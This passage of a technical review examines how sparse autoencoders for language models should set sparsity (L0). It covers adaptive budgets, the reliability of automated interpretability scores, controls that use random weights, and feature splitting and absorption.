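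Latents that differ only in the density they need do not seem to cause the same trouble. In the 50-feature experiment, the features' frequencies ranged from 5% to 34.5%, yet a BatchTopK SAE with the correct L0 of 11 learned all of them. The features had similar strengths and did not overlap, so one threshold could distinguish when each was present or absent. The objection to a common threshold is strongest if a language model's features vary widely in strength, or if some are subject to much more interference than others.

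### Budgets set by the complexity of the text

The other kind of variation is between tokens. TopK ignores it, and BatchTopK allows for it. Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, go further and predict how many latents each input needs. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate texts from 0 to 10 for qualities such as vocabulary, syntax and density of ideas. A linear probe then learned to predict the rating from the language model's activation at the last token. The SAE uses the prediction to set $k$:

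$$k = k_{min} + \frac{k_{max} - k_{min}}{1 + e^{-s(u - 0.5)}}$$

where $u$ is the predicted complexity, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $s$ sets how steeply $k$ rises. With the limits at 20 and 320, a text of middling complexity gets 170 latents. (In one illustration the number of active latents runs from 103 for the simplest texts to 394 for the most complex, although 394 exceeds the stated maximum.)

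At equal sparsity, AdaptiveK reconstructed activations better than seven other designs, including BatchTopK, in language models of up to 14 billion parameters. But the experiments with known features showed that better reconstruction does not guarantee better latents. The direct evidence on interpretability is limited. On a biomedical abstract, AdaptiveK's latents responded mainly to technical terms, while those of an ordinary TopK SAE with a $k$ of 80 also responded to words such as "been" and "aimed". For a few latents, Yao and colleagues also list the words each one promotes, which are mostly variants of a single word.

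The method also assumes that a more difficult text contains more features, but a shopping list in plain words may mention more separate things than a hard sentence about one idea. Yao and colleagues trained mainly on the last token of each passage, so their main experiments compare whole texts and do not show whether neighbouring tokens within a text need different numbers of latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mention another adaptive design, which uses the length of the activation vector instead of ratings to choose the count.

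### Budgets set by firing frequency

Group Bias Adaptation divides the budget among latents instead of tokens. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a latent should fire about as often as its feature occurs. Nobody knows these frequencies in advance, so the method splits the latents into groups, usually ten, with target frequencies that fall by a constant ratio from 10% to 0.01%.

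Training minimises reconstruction error without a sparsity penalty. Every 50 steps or so, a separate rule adjusts each latent's offset:

1. If the latent fires more often than its group's target, lower the offset, which makes it harder to activate.
2. If it hardly ever fires, raise the offset.
3. Otherwise, leave it alone.

The targets are therefore closer to ceilings than to quotas. If every latent in a dictionary of 66,000 fired at its ceiling, L0 would be about 1,200. Chen and colleagues trained an SAE of that size on Gemma-2-2B, and its L0 was 309, so its latents must mostly fire well below their ceilings. In the earlier version of the paper, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) explain that a few latents can exceed the top target because there is a limit on how far the offset can fall, and they observed several that did. Without this limit, the rule would keep suppressing a latent for a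 very common feature until it stopped firing.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, a latent can learn a feature without matching its frequency exactly. If the feature occurs on a share $f$ of inputs and the activation vector has $d$ entries, the latent's own frequency $p$ should satisfy roughly

$$f \lesssim p \lesssim \min\left(\sqrt{f},\; d f\right)$$

If a feature is active on 0.01% of tokens and the vector has 2,304 entries, a latent can find the feature while firing on 0.01% to 1% of tokens during training, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. It can therefore fire up to a hundred times too often, but it must not fire too rarely. The proof assumes that feature directions are random and that every input has the same small number of equally strong features, so these figures are only a rough guide for a language model.

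To show what goes wrong with a fixed count, Chen and colleagues built artificial data with 128 features in 42 dimensions. Half the inputs contained 3 features and half contained 20. They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction was similar enough to the feature's.

| Method | Recovered at cosine 0.8 | Recovered at cosine 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 20 active | 100% | 98.4% |
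| TopK, 30 active | 98.4% | 24.2% |
| TopK, 50 active | 94.5% | 23.4% |
| Group Bias Adaptation, targets 0.1% to 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Group Bias Adaptation, targets 0.1% to 1% | 38.3% | 3.9% |

TopK's recovery falls from 98.4% at 20 active latents to 23.4% at 50 under the stricter standard, but hardly falls under the looser one. This means that at 50, most latents were still near their features but no longer accurate.

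This is weaker evidence against a fixed count than it appears. The inputs contain 11.5 features on average and never more than 20, so Chen and colleagues tested TopK only at the maximum and above it. At 20, inputs with 3 features had 17 more latents than they needed, and recovery was still almost perfect. That agrees with the theorem of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, in which the safe $k$ for TopK is the largest number of features on any input. The drop at 30 and 50 shows the effect of exceeding that maximum, not of giving every input the same count. Testing both TopK and BatchTopK at 11 or 12 would have been more informative.

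The last row shows that Group Bias Adaptation can also fail, if its highest target is set too low. Every feature in these data occurs on about 9% of inputs. When the highest target was 1%, no latent could fire often enough, and recovery collapsed, as the lower limit in the formula predicts. Chen and colleagues recommend a highest target of 50% to avoid this. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that the experiment provides no evidence about rare features in language, because all its features are equally common. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues made half the features common and half rare. Four groups of latents recovered more features than a single group once the rare features were less than about 0.3 times as frequent as the common ones, but that comparison did not include TopK.

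On Gemma-2-2B, their SAE explained more of the variance than six others with L0 values between 305 and 469, and it had the least feature absorption. It was the worst at sparse probing, although all seven were within 0.003 of one another. But on Qwen2.5-1.5B, only 0.37% of their SAE's latents had a close match in a second run with a different random seed, compared with 0.32% for TopK. If both runs had found the model's own features, most latents should have matched.

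### A condition on each latent

If this view is right, a sparsity threshold would apply to each latent rather than to the dictionary as a whole. A latent should be active when, and only when, its feature is present. Its density would then equal the feature's frequency, and L0 would follow as the sum of the densities.

A dictionary can have the right average count even if its individual latents fire at the wrong rates. Suppose two features occur on 10% and 2% of tokens, and the latent for each fires on 6%. The average count is correct, but the first latent misses at least 40% of its feature's occurrences, and at least two thirds of the second latent's activations are on tokens where its feature is absent.

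One can check the condition, at least roughly, for a latent with a testable description. The Arabic latent that Bricken and colleagues studied is reliable when strongly active but mostly wrong when barely active. Raising the threshold for this latent alone would remove many of its errors but make it miss some Arabic. The latent fires on at most 0.16% of tokens, so switching it off completely would lower L0 by no more than 0.0016. L0 is therefore far too coarse to show whether such a latent has the right threshold.

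The condition is harder to apply to dense latents. A token either is or isn't in Arabic script, but every token has a position and every prediction has some degree of certainty. When a pair of opposite latents represents such a quantity, one of them is active on nearly every token, and "present" and "absent" only describe which side of a midpoint the value is on. Making these latents sparser would discard values near the midpoint without making the rest easier to understand.

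## Whether interpretability scores can tell one level of sparsity from another

We can use an interpretability score to find a sparsity threshold only if the score changes with L0 and nothing else affects it much. SAEBench found that automated interpretability scores are often best at a low L0. Whether that finding supports a threshold depends on how these scores work and what else affects them.

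### How the scores work

Most automated scores use two language models. The explainer reads passages on which a latent fires strongly and describes in a sentence or two what they have in common. The scorer then uses this description to predict how the latent behaves on other passages. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested all four scores that rely on such descriptions.

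In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations, so perfect predictions score 1 and random ones about 0. Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for every token.

Detection takes less compute. The scorer reads whole passages and marks each one yes or no for whether it fits the latent's description. The score is the AUC, the probability that a random passage on which the latent fires is marked higher than a random passage on which it doesn't, with yes counting as higher than no and ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

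Fuzzing applies the same idea to tokens. Some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marks fit the description. In some passages the marked tokens are the ones on which the latent fires, and in others they are not. Random guessing again scores 0.5. A description that picks out the right passages but the wrong words in them can score well on detection and badly on fuzzing.

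Purity works in the opposite direction. The scorer rates passages 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly they express the described concept. The researchers discard the passages rated 1, rank the rest by how strongly the latent fires on them, and compute the average precision, which is high if the passages with the concept come first. For example, if four passages remain and the matches rank first and third, precision is 1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the score is their average, 0.83. Purity has no fixed chance level, because a latent that ranked passages at random would score roughly the share of passages that contain the concept, and that share differs from latent to latent.

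The intruder test needs no description. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, count a latent as interpretable if a person can intuitively tell where it fires, whether or not they can put its meaning into words. Their test has four steps:

1. Sort the latent's activations by strength into ten equal groups and choose one group at random.
2. Take four short passages from that group, and a fifth on which the latent does not fire.
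3. Highlight the activating tokens in the four passages, and about as many random tokens in the fifth.
4. Ask a person or a language model which passage does not belong.

Random guessing finds the intruder 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose also tried a faster method, which checks whether a small text-embedding model places a latent's activating passages close together. Its results were near chance except for the strongest activations, and its correlation with human scores was only 0.48.

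### One latent under detection

A latent from an SAE for Pythia-160M shows how coarse a single score can be. The explainer's description was that the latent responds to algebraic equations, variable assignments and mathematical expressions, and the latent scored 0.65 on detection. Van der Ben and colleagues normally test detection on ten passages where a latent fires strongly and ten random ones where it does not.

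With ten passages of each kind and yes-or-no answers, the AUC equals the share of correct answers, so an AUC of 0.65 means the scorer classified 13 of the 20 passages correctly. For example, it might have answered yes for four of the activating passages and one of the non-activating ones. Of the 100 possible pairs of an activating and a non-activating passage, it would then have ordered 36 correctly and tied on 58. Each tie counts as half, so the total is 36 + 29 = 65 out of 100.

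A scorer that tossed a coin for each passage would get 13 or more right about 13% of the time. A detection score of 0.65 for one latent is therefore weak evidence that its description is any good. (The prompt may not have helped. It asks the scorer to look for mislabeled tokens, an instruction that belongs to fuzzing.)

Van der Ben and colleagues repeated the process five times, each time drawing ten passages at random from the latent's 100 strongest. The detection score was at least consistent, at 0.65 every time, and the descriptions were nearly identical. But the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, and purity from 0.30 to 0.79.

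### Ratings by people

Human judgement is the obvious standard for checking automated scores. In the JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had people rate latents from 81 SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. The SAEs covered three designs (Gated, TopK and JumpReLU) at three sites in each of three layers. For each combination of design, site and layer, the researchers chose the SAEs with L0 closest to 20, 75 and 150. Five raters each judged one latent from every SAE, giving 405 ratings. They saw the latents in random order, without knowing which design each came from, and answered yes, maybe or no to whether each was mostly monosemantic.

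The published comparison pools the three levels of sparsity, so it doesn't show whether interpretability differs between them. It compares SAE designs, which came out about equal. The method followed an earlier study by an overlapping team, which also compared designs and found Gated SAEs about as interpretable as ordinary ReLU ones.

SAEBench cites the JumpReLU study to support the claim that the most interpretable latents have an L0 between 20 and 200. The study's ratings can't support this, because they are pooled across sparsity levels and don't cover SAEs far outside that range. Rajamanoharan and colleagues do remark that latents that fire very often tend to be less interpretable, and that interpretability improves as SAEs get sparser, but they don't report ratings by L0.

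Someone with the original ratings could still separate them by sparsity level. Each level has 135 ratings, so its share of yes answers would have a margin of error of up to 8 percentage points, and two levels would have to differ by about 12 points to stand out from chance. This comparison might reveal a large difference between an L0 of 20 and one of 150, but it would not locate a threshold between them.

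The same study also ran simulation on 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs, with five or six levels of sparsity per design and site. Rajamanoharan and colleagues again pool the results across sparsity levels, and warn readers about this. The language model made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the descriptions, which is easier than making them on new passages.

Paulo and Belrose took their own intruder test on 56 latents from SAEs for SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% when the passages came from the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven.

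Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores on the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. The model mostly did slightly worse than the people, which suggests it was not relying on patterns too convoluted for a person to see. Two people who rated a smaller set of 40 latents agreed at 0.87. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, found the intruder only 27% of the time, so the scores depend on which model is the judge.

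The correlation between human and model ratings is good evidence that a language model can replace a person when ranking latents. However, the human raters were the authors, and every SAE had a $k$ of 32, so the correlation doesn't show that people and models would agree on whether a dictionary with 32 active latents is more readable than one with 320. If models are worse than people at spotting faint patterns, their ratings could exaggerate the difference in readability.

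The test can also show what weak activations mean, which is useful because a higher L0 allows more of them. In one version, all five passages activated the latent, but one came from a different strength group. Llama 3.1 70B identified a passage from the weakest group among four from the strongest 51% of the time, compared with the roughly 20% expected if strength made no difference to meaning. With ordinary intruders, accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower for the weakest activations than for the strongest, but still clearly better than chance. Weak activations are therefore harder to interpret than strong ones, but they still have meaning.

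### Reliability of the automated scores

Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether a latent gets the same score twice, not whether the scores measure interpretability. They used about 250 latents per experiment, from SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the process at a time, using four collections of texts, five random draws of passages, two explainer models and four wordings of the description (the original and three paraphrases).

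They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. It is 1 if every latent's score stays the same when the process changes. Values below 0.5 count as poor, and an estimate can be slightly negative if scores for the same latent differ as much as scores for different latents. In the table, the first figure is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B.

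| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Detection is the most reliable score overall, but it still depends heavily on which passages the researchers use. Fuzzing is unreliable even when only the wording of the description changes. After resampling, the ten latents with the highest simulation scores overlapped with the previous top ten no more than expected by chance.

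They then divided the variation among these four choices and the design of the SAE. Pipeline choices outweighed design for every score on both models. Design accounted for 3% or less in seven of the eight cases, and 15% in the eighth, which was detection on Apertus-8B. (Their main text puts that last figure at 11%.)

Some of this variation is real. One of the four collections is computer code, where a latent for some kind of prose may be harder to score. But the simulation rankings also differed between the Pile and C4, where specialization is a less likely explanation because both are general collections of text.

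Some of the variation between draws seems specific to this pipeline. The average simulation scores for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia-160M, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus-8B. The two models have no latents in common, yet their averages rise and fall together and nearly match. Purity follows a similar pattern. Something about each draw that both models shared, perhaps the order of the passages in the prompt, probably shifted the scores of all the latents at once. If so, another pipeline might be more reliable than this one.

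### What the reliability results mean for L0

Van der Ben and colleagues compared designs rather than levels of sparsity, since their BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs all had a $k$ of 160. Still, if the pipeline matters this much, one can't compare a score at an L0 of 32 from one paper with a score at 200 from another and attribute the difference to sparsity.

Comparisons within a single pipeline are more promising. Anything that shifts all the scores equally cancels out when both dictionaries go through the same process. Noise in the scores of individual latents averages out, so a score too noisy to rank latents can still be precise enough to compare dictionaries. For the BatchTopK SAE on Pythia-160M, detection scores had a standard deviation of about 0.095. With 250 latents from each of two similar SAEs, a difference of about 0.017 between the average scores would be distinguishable from chance.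 Simulation scores had a standard deviation of about 0.30, so the difference would have to be about 0.053.

Comparing scores across sparsity levels does not cancel out the effect of a scoring choice if that effect depends on sparsity. For example, a test might score each latent using only the ten passages that activate it most strongly. Raising L0 mostly adds weak activations, which this test leaves out, so latents could become less interpretable without any change in their scores.

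A latent's density also affects which passages can serve as non-activating examples. If a latent fires on each token independently with probability 0.2%, about 94% of 32-token passages contain no activation. At 5%, only about 19% do. The denser latent's negative examples therefore come from an unusual minority of passages, so the scoring task is different for the two latents.

A random sample of latents also usually misses the dense ones. In the earlier example of a dictionary with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 32, 30 frequent latents made up 28% of all activations. A random sample of 200 latents would miss all 30 about five times out of six. The average score would then describe the dictionary's typical latent, but a person reading the latents active on a token would often see those frequent latents that the sample left out.

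The study accidentally compares two very different levels of L0. The ReLU SAE for Apertus-8B had about 6.2% of its 65,536 latents active, or roughly 4,080 per token. The activation vector has 4,096 entries, so this SAE was hardly sparse in any useful sense, and its reconstructions were almost perfect. The table compares it with the Matryoshka SAE, which had about 160 active latents per token.

| Score | ReLU, L0 about 4,080 | Matryoshka, L0 about 160 |
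|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.637 | 0.675 |
| Detection | 0.618 | 0.619 |
| Fuzzing | 0.527 | 0.525 |
| Purity | 0.554 | 0.575 |

The two SAEs also differ in design and somewhat in width, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of L0. But if detection and fuzzing scores can stay the same with 25 times as many active latents, those scores, at least as measured here, are poorly suited to finding a sparsity threshold.

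The BatchTopK SAE, also with a $k$ of 160, did better at detection, with an average of 0.700. This isn't clear evidence in favor of sparsity, because the same SAE averaged only 0.617 in the experiment on explainers, with nominally the same texts, explainer and scorer. The gap between the two scores is too large to be due to chance in samples of this size, so something else about the two experiments must have differed.

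### SAEs with frozen random parts

Sceptics raise a more basic doubt, which is whether a high score shows that an SAE has learned anything about the language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by training SAEs with one part held at or near random values. They used three versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the dictionary directions stay random, and only the encoder and the offsets learn.
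- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
- With a frozen encoder, the directions that determine when each latent fires stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

Most of the results are for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents. The interpretability scores come from GPT-4o-mini, which described each of 200 random latents and then sorted 100 passages by whether they activated the latent. Half of the passages did, so guessing would give 0.5. The fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

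The next table gives their other results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs. The results for the frozen decoder and encoder use the type of random starting values they chose for their main comparisons.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
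| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs and that the usual measures therefore can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. The claim that the baselines match is somewhat overstated, because no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The soft-frozen version comes closest on interpretability and RAVEL, but the frozen decoder comes closest on probing and does much worse on RAVEL.

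Trained SAEs also keep some clear advantages over frozen versions. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, they explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better at one-latent probing in 21 and at RAVEL in 20. With only three runs each, a non-significant difference is not good evidence that two SAEs are equal. When the probe could use five latents, the trained SAE in the table scored about 5 percentage points above the best baseline and about 13 above the soft-frozen SAE.

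The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction orthogonal to that starting point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a similarity of 0.6 allows a great deal of learning. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any latent can point exactly at a given feature is less than one in $10^{315}$, which rules out exact matches, but a latent can still point partly towards a feature.

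Automated interpretability scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Chanin's audit found that shuffling the decoder directions left these scores unchanged, so we shouldn't expect freezing the decoder to lower them much. Freezing the encoder is a fairer control. Dictionaries with a frozen encoder score far worse, so the scores do reflect some of what training adds.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mainly worry that a low L0 tilts dictionary directions towards correlated features. In the example with French and legal text, the best tilt was about 32 degrees. A typical soft-frozen latent must be more than 50 degrees away from any feature, yet these latents have an interpretability score of 0.88. A high score therefore can't rule out the kind of damage that a low L0 is supposed to cause.

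Korznikov and colleagues varied L0 from 80 to 320 for their other measures but scored interpretability only at 160, so we don't know whether the gap in interpretability scores between trained and frozen SAEs widens or narrows as dictionaries get sparser.

They also ran an experiment with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of which were active at a time. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. When some features were much more common than others, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. TopK recovered 43%. In this experiment, setting L0 to its true value was not enough to recover most of the features, and the reconstruction error did not reveal the problem.

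### Transformers with random weights

Another control is to randomize the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs with a $k$ of 32 on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. One was the model before training. In the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, in one case throughout the model and in the other everywhere except the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back.

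The negative control fed the trained model new random noise in place of a token's usual vector each time the token appeared. A latent therefore had no consistent relation to the text, so no description should have predicted where it activated.

Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 latents from each SAE and scored the explanations by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Detection scoring gave similar results. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

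Fuzzing is the least reliable of the four scores, but it did separate the control from the rest, which makes it less likely that it failed to detect a difference. A better explanation for the similar scores is that a random transformer still passes on information about its input. Each token starts with its own vector, and random weights scramble that vector without erasing it. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for a particular word, and "fires on this word" is an easy description to score. Bricken and colleagues had seen many such latents in their one-layer model with shuffled weights.

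Heap and colleagues suggest that the random network may also preserve superposition. If the input is a sum of a few directions from a large set, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $WDz$, a sum of equally few directions from a different set. In toy experiments, passing data through a small random network even made some of it easier to reconstruct sparsely. They do not determine which effect matters more in a real transformer.

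One way to find out what training adds is to use entropy to measure how widely a latent's activation is spread across different tokens. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rises in later layers, as one would expect if latents there respond to ideas that many words can express. In random models, it is generally lower and does not rise in the same way.

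Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score does not prove that SAEs have found something the model learned. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models, and they cite an earlier study in which SAEs extracted much more structure from a trained chess-playing transformer than from a random one. A latent for one word can look meaningful because words are good evidence of what a text is about, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork depends on the whole position.

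In Heap and colleagues' results, latents that track a single word score well even when the model has learned nothing. If lowering L0 makes more latents word-specific, average scores will therefore rise whether or not the dictionary reveals more about the model. They tried only one other sparsity level, a $k$ of 16 on Pythia-160M, and the similarity between trained and random models persisted.

### A test that could support a threshold

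No existing score is good enough to justify a cut-off in L0. Automated scores depend too much on the pipeline and can be high for uninformative latents, while human ratings either pool several sparsity levels or cover only one. They support the weaker claim that many SAE latents are readable at the sparsity levels people have tried.

A suitable experiment would be laborious, but it needs no new methods:

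1. Train SAEs of one design and width on one layer of one language model, with L0 at perhaps eight levels from 10 to 1,280 and several random seeds at each.
2. At every level, train two controls with the same L0: an SAE with a frozen random encoder, and an ordinary SAE on a copy of the language model with random weights.
3. Pair each trained latent with control latents of about the same density, so that differences in how often they fire can't explain a difference in score.
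4. Score all of them in one pipeline, using intruder tests with passages from the whole range of activation strengths. People should judge a sample at every level of L0 to check that the language model's agreement with them does not change with sparsity.
5. Report the gap between trained and control latents at each level, along with the raw scores and the entropy over tokens.

Researchers should average interpretability scores both with every latent counting equally and with latents weighted by how often they fire. The unweighted average describes the dictionary as a whole, while the weighted average describes the latents active on a typical token. Comparing latents from different sparsity levels that fire equally often would also show whether L0 affects the scores directly or only because latents in a sparser dictionary fire less often.

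If intruder scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 across latents, which is a guess, then a manageable sample of 1,000 latents per sparsity level would be enough to detect differences of about 2 percentage points between levels.

If there is a threshold, the gap in scores between trained and control latents would stay steady up to some L0 and shrink quickly beyond it. It is quite possible that the gap would shrink gradually instead. The experiment would then measure how much readability is lost with each increase in L0, and people would still have to decide how much loss to accept.

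## What happens to concepts when fewer latents may fire

Every latent in a dictionary can have a clear description even when the dictionary divides up concepts differently from the language model. This is another problem that a score would miss, even if it reliably separated trained dictionaries from random ones. A tight limit on active latents encourages this mismatch, because one latent that covers two concepts uses less of the limit than two separate latents.

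### Three colours and three shapes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) consider a network that represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). A dictionary with a latent for each colour and each shape has six latents, and two are active for any coloured shape. A dictionary with a latent for each combination has nine, but only one is active at a time. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, so once there is room for nine latents, the second scores better on an objective that rewards sparsity.

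An L1 penalty is also lower when one latent represents both concepts. If the colour and shape directions have length one and are perpendicular, a blue square activates "blue" and "square" at 1 each, for a total of 2. The sum of the two directions has length √2, so a single "blue square" latent with a direction of length one activates at about 1.41. Using the combined latent cuts L0 from 2 to 1 and lowers the L1 penalty by 29%.

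All nine latents would do well on a test of readability. "Blue square" is a precise label, and the latent fires on every blue square and on nothing else. But the dictionary has no latent for blue, so someone who switched off "blue square" to remove blue would leave blue circles and blue triangles untouched. The combined dictionary would also represent new combinations poorly. If the training data contained no green triangles, this dictionary would have no latent for them, but the six-latent dictionary could describe one with its existing latents for green and triangle.

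The decoder still contains the colours. "Blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because they share the blue component, while "blue square" and "red circle" have a similarity of 0. A reader who sees only which latents are active cannot see these relationships.

The nine latents misrepresent the network if it computes with colour and shape separately. But if it also has a dedicated direction for blue squares, that direction should have its own latent. Bricken and colleagues thought that their model did represent some combinations, such as "the" in physics text. Sparsity can't show which case holds, because the combined dictionary is sparser in both.

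### Splitting as width grows and as L0 falls

Researchers first noticed a related effect called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that became three latents in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII characters. Templeton and colleagues found that a larger dictionary had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one had missed. A larger dictionary can therefore split concepts into narrower ones or add new ones.

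Leask and colleagues separated these two effects by moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the dictionary represents the same information twice. As a shortcut, they counted a latent in their GPT-2 dictionaries as new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary.

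Their eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small ranged in width from 768 to 98,304 latents, while L0 stayed between 35 and 44. The mean share of latents active on a token therefore fell from about 4.6% to 0.04%, although the number active was slightly higher in the widest dictionary than in the narrowest. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were new compared with the smallest, including one that fires on the phrase "make sure". The remaining 879 resembled latents that the smaller dictionary already had. Some resembled several of them, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

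Concepts can therefore split and combine as width grows, even if L0 hardly changes. The best evidence for the effect of L0 at a fixed width comes from Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024). In *A is for Absorption*, they studied Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, using a concept with an indisputable right answer, the first letter of a token. For each letter, they trained a classifier on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on, and counted a split whenever another latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. In one dictionary, the letter L had two latents, one for "l" and one for "L", and using both raised the score by about 0.08. At both widths, letters split more often when L0 was lower.

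These results suggest that a wider dictionary has spare latents, and that pressure for sparsity leads it to use them on concepts it already covers. A comma might activate a general latent for punctuation and a specific one for commas. If the comma latent's direction also includes the punctuation component, only that latent has to fire, and the general one can stay off. Once every punctuation mark has such a latent, the general one is no longer needed and can disappear.

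A split is not always harmful. Chanin and colleagues point out that the two L latents are easy to find and that a pair may be more useful than a single latent for some purposes.

### The word that the S latent skips

Specific latents sometimes replace a general latent on only some of its tokens, which is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. In a Gemma Scope dictionary with an L0 of 59, they found a latent that seems to mean "starts with S" and has an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most tokens that begin with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead.

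The "short" latent also carries information about spelling. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that a trained classifier uses to detect an initial S, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But it fires about five times as strongly as the main latent, so it adds roughly as much of the S direction. Zeroing the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for S when asked for the word's first letter, but had no significant effect once the S component had been removed from the latent's direction.

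An SAE can make this change without any loss of reconstruction. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short", perpendicular and of length one. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The encoder of the S latent reads $f_1 - \delta f_2$, and the decoder of the "short" latent writes $f_2 + \delta f_1$. On the word "short", the S latent activates at $1-\delta$ and the "short" latent at 1, so the reconstruction is

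$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

which is correct for every $\delta$. If both features are on for a share $p_{11}$ of tokens and the general one alone for a share $p_{10}$, the average L1 penalty is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

With shares of 5% and 20%, the penalty falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. The proof assumes that the "short" latent's direction can grow longer than one, which is not allowed in many SAEs. If its length is fixed at one, the latent has to activate more strongly, but the penalty still falls to about 0.27.

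TopK designs have no such penalty, but absorption still frees a place among the active latents for something else. In a toy experiment with 12 features, a BatchTopK SAE also showed clear absorption. Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general feature varied slightly, its latent usually stayed on alongside the specific feature's latent, but with an activation of 0.22 instead of 1.

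To measure absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues followed these steps for each letter:

1. Train a classifier on the raw activations to detect the letter, and find the latent or split latents that represent it.
2. Collect the tokens that the classifier gets right but on which none of those latents fires.
3. On each of these tokens, estimate how much zeroing each active latent would reduce the model's score for the correct letter relative to the others.
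4. Count the token as a case of absorption if one latent matters far more than the rest and its direction contains some of the classifier's direction.
5. Divide the number of cases by the number of tokens that the classifier gets right.

The method probably underestimates absorption, since it ignores cases where the main latent fires weakly or where several latents absorb the feature together. In Gemma 2 2B, it also works only up to layer 17, because after that layer the model moves the spelling information to a later token.

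Every dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones, had some absorption, and the rate rose as L0 fell or width increased. At a high L0, the letter latents caught more of the right tokens but also fired on more wrong ones. The F1 score was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. The best L0 also varied by letter, from the lowest available for rare letters such as Z to around 30 to 50 for others. No dictionary matched the classifier on the raw activations.

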